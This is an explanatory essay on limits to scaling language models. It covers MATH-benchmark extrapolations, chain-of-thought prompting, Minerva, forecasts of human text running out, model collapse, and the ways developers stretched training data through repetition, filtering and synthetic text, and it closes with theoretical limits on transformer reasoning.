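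A computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 percent of a sample right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent. The language models got between 3.0 and 6.9 percent. Size made little difference. The GPT-2 models that the team had trained on mathematics got 5.4 percent with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9 percent with 1.5 billion. The largest GPT-3, without that training, got 5.2 percent.

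Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in size would keep adding the same number of percentage points. They calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent, more than 500 billion trillion times as many as GPT-3 has. The results for the smallest and largest GPT-2 models lead to the same figure. A fifteenfold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to about 10^35.

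They concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problems and that progress would probably need "new algorithmic advancements". Their own results contained a hint that size was not the obstacle. The smallest GPT-2, which had trained on extra mathematics exercises, did about as well as a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not trained on them.

They had also tried letting the model write out a solution before answering, but accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent. Writing out steps ought to help, because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the steps give it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. The team suspected that one mistake in the working led to others, and expected the approach to become useful once models made fewer mistakes.

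### Chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that large models solved many more problems if the prompt contained a few examples with the steps written out. An ordinary prompt contains pairs of questions and answers, and the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the change as adding a chain of thought between each question and its answer.

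In the standard example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. An ordinary prompt gives this question and the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt adds that Roger started with five balls, that two cans of three make six, and that five plus six is 11. After a few examples like this, the most probable continuation of a new question is a worked solution, so the model generates one and uses its earlier steps as input for the later ones.

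Wei and colleagues reported that the ability appeared only in sufficiently large models. With eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained specially for such problems and paired with a second model to check the answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives GSM8K scores for three sizes of PaLM with chain-of-thought prompts. The model with 8 billion parameters solved 4.1 percent of the problems, the one with 62 billion solved 33.0 percent, and the largest solved 56.5 percent.

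Supporters of scaling can fairly claim chain-of-thought prompting as a success, because the ability grew steeply with size and nobody changed the network or its training. Writing out steps had only made GPT-2's output more confused. Branwen had complained in 2020 that bad prompts were hiding some of what GPT-3 could do. But the larger models had not used this ability in ordinary tests, so a curve of their scores would not have revealed it, and somebody had to think of asking for the steps. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore a new technique that worked because of scale, and it supports the pure scaling claim only partly.

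### Minerva

In June 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google applied the technique to MATH using Minerva, a set of models they made by training the three PaLM models further on about 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They kept the formulas in the web pages, which ordinary processing often strips out.

They also had Minerva solve each problem many times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. This is called majority voting. It works because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the wrong answers tend to be spread out. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the smaller ones wrote 256.

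The table gives the percentage of MATH problems that each model solved after seeing four worked examples.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

With voting, a model with 62 billion parameters, about a third the size of GPT-3, passed the 40 percent that had been projected to require 10^35 parameters. The extrapolation failed because the method changed. PaLM, which had no special training in mathematics, gained only 7.3 points from a roughly sixtyfold increase in size, and its largest version did worse than the smallest Minerva. If its gains had continued at that rate, PaLM would have needed more than 10^19 parameters to reach 40 percent.

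Hendrycks and colleagues were far too pessimistic about how soon models would reach 40 percent, but right that larger versions of the same models would not get there at any practical size. They had called for "breakthroughs", but the new methods were less dramatic: better training text, a different prompt and a vote. Scale also made these methods more effective. Minerva improved with each increase in size, even though the largest version was trained on much less of the mathematical text than the others.

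Memorization does not seem to explain the scores. The team searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems on which the middle-sized model's correct answers had won the most votes, and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and it did about as well on the new versions. The team estimated that only about 8 percent of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

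Minerva had no calculator and no symbolic component, so if Marcus thought this kind of progress required a hybrid, he was wrong. But its arithmetic was still the kind he had complained about. The largest model added 10-digit numbers correctly more than 80 percent of the time, and 18-digit numbers just over 20 percent of the time. The rule for addition is the same at any length, so a simple symbolic program that follows it makes no mistakes at either length.

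## 2022 to 2024: the forecast that human text would run out

Minerva did better than PaLM partly because Google had found more mathematical text to train it on. The Chinchilla result, published a few months earlier, suggested that text of every kind might soon be in short supply. A shortage of text was an objection to scaling that didn't depend on any view about meaning or symbols, because someone could accept that every extra token made models better and still doubt that there were enough tokens.

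### Why text became scarce

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and calculated how many tokens a network of each size would need to make the best use of its computation.

| Parameters | Existing model of about that size | Tokens used | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
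| 175 billion | GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| 280 billion | Gopher | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| 520 billion | Megatron-Turing NLG | 270 billion | 11.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | | | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | | | 216.2 trillion |

GPT-3 was trained on about a twelfth of the text it needed, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, on about a fortieth. Larger training budgets would make the shortage worse, since the amount of text now had to grow in proportion to the network's size.

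The blogger nostalgebraist's popular post *chinchilla's wild implications* estimated that there was only enough high-quality text for a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later pointed out that the post relied on the published constants of the Chinchilla formula, which make a shortage of text look more harmful than it is. The post also underestimated the supply of text. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the number used to train Chinchilla.

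### The first forecast

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch projected how much text developers would want and how much would exist, to estimate the year when demand would catch up with supply.

They projected demand in two ways. The largest training sets contained about 2 trillion words and had been doubling in size roughly every 16 months, and one projection continued that trend. The other started from forecasts of computing power and assumed that developers would follow the Chinchilla advice to increase the amount of text in proportion to the square root of the computation.

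To estimate supply, they focused on high-quality text, meaning text that had passed a filter such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or Reddit users' votes. They estimated up to 170 million scientific papers of about 6,000 words each, or roughly a trillion words. Digitized books added 0.6 to 1.8 trillion, and public code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. They assumed that these three sources would make up 30 to 50 percent of a high-quality training set, as in existing ones, and scaled the total up to about 9 trillion words. They expected this stock to grow by 4 or 5 percent a year, in line with the world economy.

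The stock was growing too slowly to keep up with demand, and the team expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. The supply of all text, including social media posts and recorded speech, was far larger, at between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words. Reaching the upper end would require something like recording everyone's phone calls, messages and video meetings. The team still expected developers to run out of this text between 2030 and 2050.

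### The second forecast

In June 2024 Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a new version under the same title. They now estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80 percent chance that developers would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

Epoch AI's summary attributes the roughly thirtyfold increase in its estimate over two years mainly to two findings about training. The first forecast had assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better than curated text, and this raised the estimate fivefold. Other researchers found that a model could train on the same text several times without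 much loss of quality, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Multiplying the original estimate of about 10 trillion tokens by both factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, close to the new figure.

The 300 trillion figure includes an allowance for training on the same text more than once. Without it, the figure would be roughly 60 to 150 trillion. The revision also shows that the supply depends on what developers know how to use, so any date for when it will run out is provisional.

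Demand had sped up as well, and training sets were now growing about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, that rate gives 36 trillion in 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and 498 trillion in 2028. The time needed to reach 300 trillion is

ln(300 / 15) / ln(2.4) = 3.4 years

The date depends little on the size of the stock. Developers would reach the limit after 2.2 years if only 100 trillion tokens exist, and after 4.8 years with ten times as many. The date depends more on how fast training sets grow. At the slower rate used in the 2022 paper, 300 trillion tokens would last 5.7 years.

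The team's projection of computing power pointed to a similar date. They expected training runs of about 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens, which is the size of the stock given in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

Developers could run out of human text sooner if they kept training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was trained on about ten times as many tokens as the Chinchilla advice suggests. Epoch's model projected that text would run out in 2027 if developers used five times the recommended amount, and in 2025 if they used a hundred times as much, which could be profitable under some assumptions about demand.

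### What the forecast did not claim

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource (Fortune, 2024). But the forecast covered only public text written by people, and it did not predict that AI would stop improving once developers had used all of it.

Developers could still train larger networks on the same text. Epoch AI estimated that this could improve models by as much as up to a hundredfold increase in computation would, before progress levelled off. In the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens has a data penalty of about 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. Most of the improvement from more text would therefore come before the text ran out.

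The 2024 version named three possible ways to keep scaling beyond the supply of human text: synthetic data, which models write themselves; transfer from other kinds of data, such as images and video; and training methods that learn more from each token. At the time, synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Better training methods were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but nobody knew how much of that came from better use of data.

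Villalobos and colleagues were less hopeful about private text. Posts on closed platforms and instant messages could raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also violate people's privacy, and competing companies each control part of it. Choosing better text from the existing stock seemed to bring only modest gains.

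The team expected the search for alternatives to succeed, partly because a shortage would give companies a reason to spend much more on it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still called the problem surmountable. The forecast is good evidence against the pure scaling claim, because the team thought the existing approach would need something new, though they did not expect deep learning as a whole to stall.

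### Websites that block crawlers

Public text was also becoming harder to collect. AI developers gather it with crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training collections. They used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to see how the rules had changed since 2016.

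Text counted as restricted if its website completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive. The restricted share of all three collections rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. News sites changed most, and nearly 45 percent of the news text in this group was now restricted. Websites' terms of service covered more text than these blocks did, restricting crawling or AI use for about 45 percent of the text in C4, one of the three collections.

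These figures overstate what any one developer lost. Among C4's most important sources, sites with 26 percent of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4 percent blocked Meta's. About 4.5 percent of websites mistakenly blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it does not use and left its real crawler unblocked. The requests in robots.txt have no legal force, most crawlers ignore terms of service, and a new restriction does not affect copies that developers already have.

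The restrictions would also have little effect on Epoch's date. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, losing 7 percent of the stock brings the limit forward by one month, and losing 45 percent by eight. The change in the kind of text available is more serious, because a developer who respects the restrictions loses much of the news and discussion on the web and is left with older text and a larger share of pages from shops and other organizations.

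### Model collapse

Synthetic data was the most obvious substitute for human text, but it seemed to have a serious flaw. A model trained on the output of an earlier model also learns that model's mistakes. Over many generations, the mistakes can build up until the output has little in common with the original text. Researchers call this model collapse, and it could also happen by accident as people fill the web with chatbot text.

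A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Someone could draw 100 numbers at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then use the sample's mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation) to define a second bell curve. They could then draw 100 numbers from the second curve, fit a third to those, and keep going.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that each new variance is the previous one multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. With 100 numbers, the factor is typically about 14 percent above or below 1. These errors do not cancel out, because a 14 percent rise followed by a 14 percent fall leaves only 98 percent of the variance. The variance typically shrinks by about 1 percent per round, which brings the standard deviation to around 0.6 after 100 rounds and below 0.01 after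 1,000. The mean also drifts, because nothing ties the later curves to the original numbers.

Something similar happens to words when a model copies their frequencies. If a rare word doesn't appear in one generation's text, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it never returns. Suresh and colleagues calculated that a word with 10 occurrences in the original text has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 10 generations and at least about a 10 percent chance of surviving 100. A word with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to survive all 100. Collapse is inevitable in these simple models, but it is slow when there is a lot of data.

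In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. Then they split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model's output to train another, and so on.

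When the later models were trained without any of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28, an increase in loss of about 0.34. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The result depended heavily on removing the human text. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each generation, performance fell only slightly, and later researchers proposed adding synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). The team had also generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so would tend to leave out rare wording even if the model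 had learned it perfectly. The team did not filter the output for quality before the next round of training.

Shumailov and colleagues specified that the danger came from "indiscriminate" use of generated text. Their experiment is good evidence that a model cannot replace human writing by training repeatedly on its own output, but it provides little evidence about synthetic data that somebody has checked. They also expected text written before chatbots spread to become more valuable, which would favour companies that had collected it early.

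### Peak data

On 13 December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told an audience at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He said that computing power was still growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet".

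Ilya Sutskever called the moment when data runs out "peak data", and The Decoder used the phrase in its headline, *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*. He also called data the fossil fuel of AI, and Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying that "now we've run out".

Taken literally, Sutskever's claim went further than Epoch's published evidence. The web was still growing, though far too slowly to keep up with demand, and Epoch's estimate of the effective stock was about 20 times the size of Llama 3's training set. Sutskever may have meant that the leading companies had already used most of the text they considered worth having, but he gave no figures to confirm this. The comparison with fossil fuel is also imperfect, because training on a book does not use it up, and Epoch's higher estimate depended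 partly on reusing the same text.

Elon Musk similarly claimed that AI developers had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. According to the website Data Stewards, the *AI Index Report 2026* still warned of "peak data" and gave 2026 to 2032 as a possible range.

Sutskever still expected AI to keep improving. In the same talk, he said that superintelligent machines "obviously" lay ahead, and suggested that developers could build them using synthetic data, agents that act more independently, and more computation when a model answers a question. For instance, a model could compare several answers before choosing one, much as Minerva had done with its majority vote.

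## 2023 to 2026: how developers trained past the supply of human text

When Sutskever announced "peak data" in December 2024, developers already had ways to work around the limited supply of human text. They could train on the same text several times, choose it more carefully, or add text written by models.

### Repeating the same text

Most early large language models went through their training text once. A second pass costs nothing but computation, though each pass teaches a model less than the one before, because the model has already learned some of what the text contains. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how quickly the benefit fades. They summarized the result as

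D′ = U + U × k × (1 − e^(−r/k))

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and k is a constant estimated at 15.4. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as all the passes combined, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula.

Four passes over the same text (r = 3) are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

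Muennighoff and colleagues also found that programming code could make up half of the training data without lowering scores on ordinary language tasks, so a developer who has only prose could double the supply again by adding code. But Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allowed for several passes over the data, so the first few repetitions don't add to it.

The 2023 formula is too optimistic about large numbers of passes. It assumes that an extra pass never does harm, and the team left out most of the runs in which it did. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, using models of up to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. But the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in short training runs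 and about ten in long ones. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong could compare, training on repeated text gave a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. These models had overfitted, meaning they had adapted to details of the training text that don't help with new text. Larger models were more prone to this. On a fixed collection, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for pure scaling, because developers can reuse the same text fewer times as they enlarge the network.

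According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), repeating training data causes faster overfitting in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the largest recent models have this design.

### Using more computation on fixed text

Better training can reduce overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss possible with unlimited computation. With the usual settings, the loss eventually rose as they added passes over the text or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

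The first remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and so makes it harder for the network to memorize. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and the loss then kept falling as the models grew. The second was to train several models separately and average their outputs, a method called ensembling. Models that start from different random parameters may pick up different patterns in the same text. Even an ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

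Extrapolating its results to unlimited computation, the team estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match both remedies combined. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit.

Llama 3's training set was about 75,000 times larger than the one in the main experiment. The team's fitted curves predict that the savings will persist with more text, but nobody has published a test near that scale. Such savings also stretch the supply of text only by a fixed factor. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, using text five times as efficiently would delay a shortage by less than two years.

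Another approach is to hide different words on each pass through the text, so that the model has something new to predict. Diffusion language models learn by filling in hidden words, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they learned more from repeated text than models trained to predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added word hiding to next-token prediction and estimated that it helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

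### Choosing better text

Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and throw most of it away. Simple rules remove pages with repetitive text or hardly any common words such as "the" and "and". A small classifier then scores the remaining pages for quality. One widely used open collection contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, filtered from a pool of 240 trillion.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such work had achieved. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

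Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 1/59,000 of what Chinchilla used. Under Chinchilla's guidelines, that is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had about 9 billion tokens, so the 12-fold gain probably came from better text rather than more of it.

Patel and Han warned that the gain might be smaller for large models. A small network has little capacity, and junk data uses up some of what it needs, while a large one may be able to learn from almost anything. They also thought their measure undervalued work on model design, much of which had made very large training runs possible. They had not tested whether synthetic data could extend a dataset without hurting performance. If it could not, they wrote, the main source of progress in pretraining would stall, though they had no particular reason to expect that.

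The first warning has experimental support. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtering, but with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been put in random order. A model can still learn from a scrambled sentence about the capital of France because "France" and "Paris" remain close together.

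The usable supply of text therefore depends on how much computing a developer can use, since pages that are useless to a small model may be useful to a very large one. Developers still have reason to filter for now. Mohri and colleagues estimated that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far.

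At present budgets, the more strictly a developer filters its text, the more often the model must repeat what remains. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for models with 350 million parameters, 3.6 passes over carefully selected German text beat one pass over a random selection. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, however, a single pass over unfiltered text beat repeated passes over strictly filtered text, and a moderate filter with moderate repetition was probably better than either. The best compromise is hard to find with small trials. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a full training run repeats a scarce source many more times than a trial with the same mixture does, so a mixture that works in the trial can fail in the full run.

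### Having models write the text

Synthetic data comes in several forms, which differ in where the information comes from. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing web page, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, so the facts still come from the page. For a synthetic textbook, the model gets only a topic or an outline and writes a chapter from what it learned in training, including any mistakes.

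A model can also write problems and solutions, which a program then checks. The program might run code on test cases and discard every solution that fails. The check adds information the model did not have about which of its attempts were right. This helps explain why synthetic data succeeded first in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses the same source of information.

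Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare rephrased text, synthetic textbooks and ordinary web text. At the larger training budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could also have done.

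In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rephrased text with a stronger baseline, the best filtered web collection they tested. They generated over a trillion tokens, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. Models trained on the filtered web collection scored 13.8. Of eight rephrasing instructions from earlier work, only one clearly beat that score, and rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1. Four new formats did better when the team mixed them half and half with original web text.

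| Format of the rewritten pages | Mixed with web text | Rewritten pages only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with solution | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Table with a question | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Tutorial | 14.3 | 12.3 |

Some of the improvement may come from training on text that resembles the tests. Models trained on the new formats also did worse than the web baseline on two tests of common sense, so the rewriting seems to lose something that ordinary writing contains.

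Using a stronger model to write the training text did not help much. With the mathematics format, a model with 1 billion parameters produced slightly better training text than one with 27 billion, which makes it less likely that the trained models were just copying the knowledge of a more capable one. Variety in the text mattered more. One model followed the instructions every time but began 115 of 1,000 samples with the same words, and its text was less useful than that of a model that finished only 68 percent of its solutions.

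Rewriting can turn some of the web pages that developers would normally discard into usable training text. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality collection with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Rewriting good text can also work better than repeating it word for word. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), text generated from a small human collection gave better results than repeated passes over that collection. Generating this text took 27 percent of the total computation for a model with 400 million parameters and 19 percent for one with 1.1 billion.

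Synthetic data can be useful even when it isn't natural language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. This saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining for a model with 3 billion parameters. The team found no consistent evidence for earlier researchers' idea that the sequences teach something like grammar.

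Some developers now use trillions of tokens of synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, produced for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens for a Korean model, whose training data was up to 64 percent synthetic in the later phases. Good Korean text is much scarcer than good English text, so the model's developers ran into the shortage earlier.

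Other developers avoid synthetic pretraining text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human text. The company used no synthetic data at that stage and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the text it collected. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 97 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so synthetic pretraining text is evidently not essential for a strong model of this size.

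### The reply to model collapse

None of this fits well with the fear of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had found collapse when each generation of models learned only from the previous generation's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers keep the human text, and that errors stay bounded when generated text is added to it.

The earlier bell-curve example shows why. When each new sample replaces the last, every round adds a fresh random error to the mean, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. Now suppose that someone keeps all the old numbers, including the original real ones. In round n, the new numbers are only 1/n of the pile, so their error moves the mean by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the expected squared error. The total is

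1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the error of the first round. However many rounds there are, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extended the result to a wider range of statistical models.

Even so, the error is larger at the end than after the first round. Keeping the real numbers prevents collapse, but the generated numbers contain no new information about the original curve. Synthetic text can improve a model only if it draws on another source of information, such as a program that checks answers or a human-written page that the model rewrites.

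Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. One of its comparisons keeps the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. That is a good argument against replacing human text a developer already has, but a developer who has run out of new human text is deciding whether to add synthetic text to the human text it already has. *Position* (2025) also stresses that predictions of collapse depend on whether new data replaces the old or is added to it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse even when new data is added to the old, though sufficiently well-behaved ones need not.

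Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse in models trained on rephrased text, but synthetic textbooks caused some of the damage that the theory predicts. They tested only one generation of synthetic text, so errors could not build up over several generations.

### The forecast in December 2026

Epoch AI's 2024 projection implied training sets of about 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. The table lists some publicly known sizes. The figures up to February 2026 come from the website *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and the DeepSeek-V4 figure comes from the data company Kili Technology.

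| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 25 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | 32 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 33.6 trillion |

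The projection was accurate for 2025, but all the 2026 models in the table were trained on far fewer than 86 trillion tokens, and on fewer than Llama 4 Scout. The public figures cannot show whether these developers ran short of text worth using or found better uses for their computation, such as reinforcement learning.

The largest training set in the table is 13 percent of Epoch AI's 300-trillion-token estimate of the stock of human text. That estimate includes an allowance for repetition, without which the share would be between a quarter and two-thirds. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year again from 40 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in 2029, within the forecast's range of 2026 to 2032.

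Most of the models in the table have downloadable weights and are not the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how many tokens their leading models train on, how often they repeat them or how many are synthetic. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the large laboratories use synthetic data widely. They compare a modern model to a container ship that can carry "hundreds of trillions of tokens", but cite no figures for specific models. If some training sets are already that large, their developers may have reached Epoch AI's limit without announcing it.

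## 2023 to 2024: the evidence that language models could not reason or plan

The last objection on Amodei's list was that language models could not reason, and more text, human or synthetic, would not have satisfied the critics who raised it. The objection covered three claims. One was that the models are unreliable, solving a problem but failing on a nearly identical one. Another was that they get even their right answers by matching the problem to remembered examples rather than working it out. The most ambitious was that the transformer, the design behind all the leading models, cannot do some kinds of reasoning however large it is.

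Scaling could plausibly fix unreliability. If models were matching examples from their training text instead of reasoning, scaling might only hide the problem, because a larger model trained on more text has more examples to match. A limit of the architecture would be a wall in the strictest sense, since scaling the same architecture would not remove it.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

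A transformer has a fixed number of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next. The number of layers therefore sets the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. A longer question gives every layer more work but doesn't lengthen that chain.

For some problems this is enough. A program can count a thousand votes in parallel, since no vote affects another. It is harder to follow a ball under one of five cups while somebody swaps them, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, shortens the work to about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few.

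Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this limit. They assumed that the numbers inside the network are just precise enough to point to any position in the input. A transformer that answers immediately can then solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuit can have more gates for longer inputs, but not more layers. Complexity theorists call this class of problems TC⁰, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) showed that transformers remain in it even with much higher precision.

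The class appears to exclude checking whether a string fits an arbitrary grammar, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and planning in general. These exclusions rest on conjectures that certain classes of problems are different.

Merrill and Sabharwal saw this as a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". Developers can train transformers at massive scale because much of the work runs in parallel, but any equally parallel design would probably have a similar limit. Adding parameters to each layer would not remove that limit.

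The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it covers only exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs. If GPT-3 had learned the shortcut for the cups, its 96 layers could handle far more swaps than its prompt could hold, even if each round took several layers.

### What written steps add

The theorem also did not cover chain of thought. Each token a model writes takes another pass through all its layers, so writing a thousand tokens can make the chain of dependent operations about a thousand times longer. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass handles only one swap.

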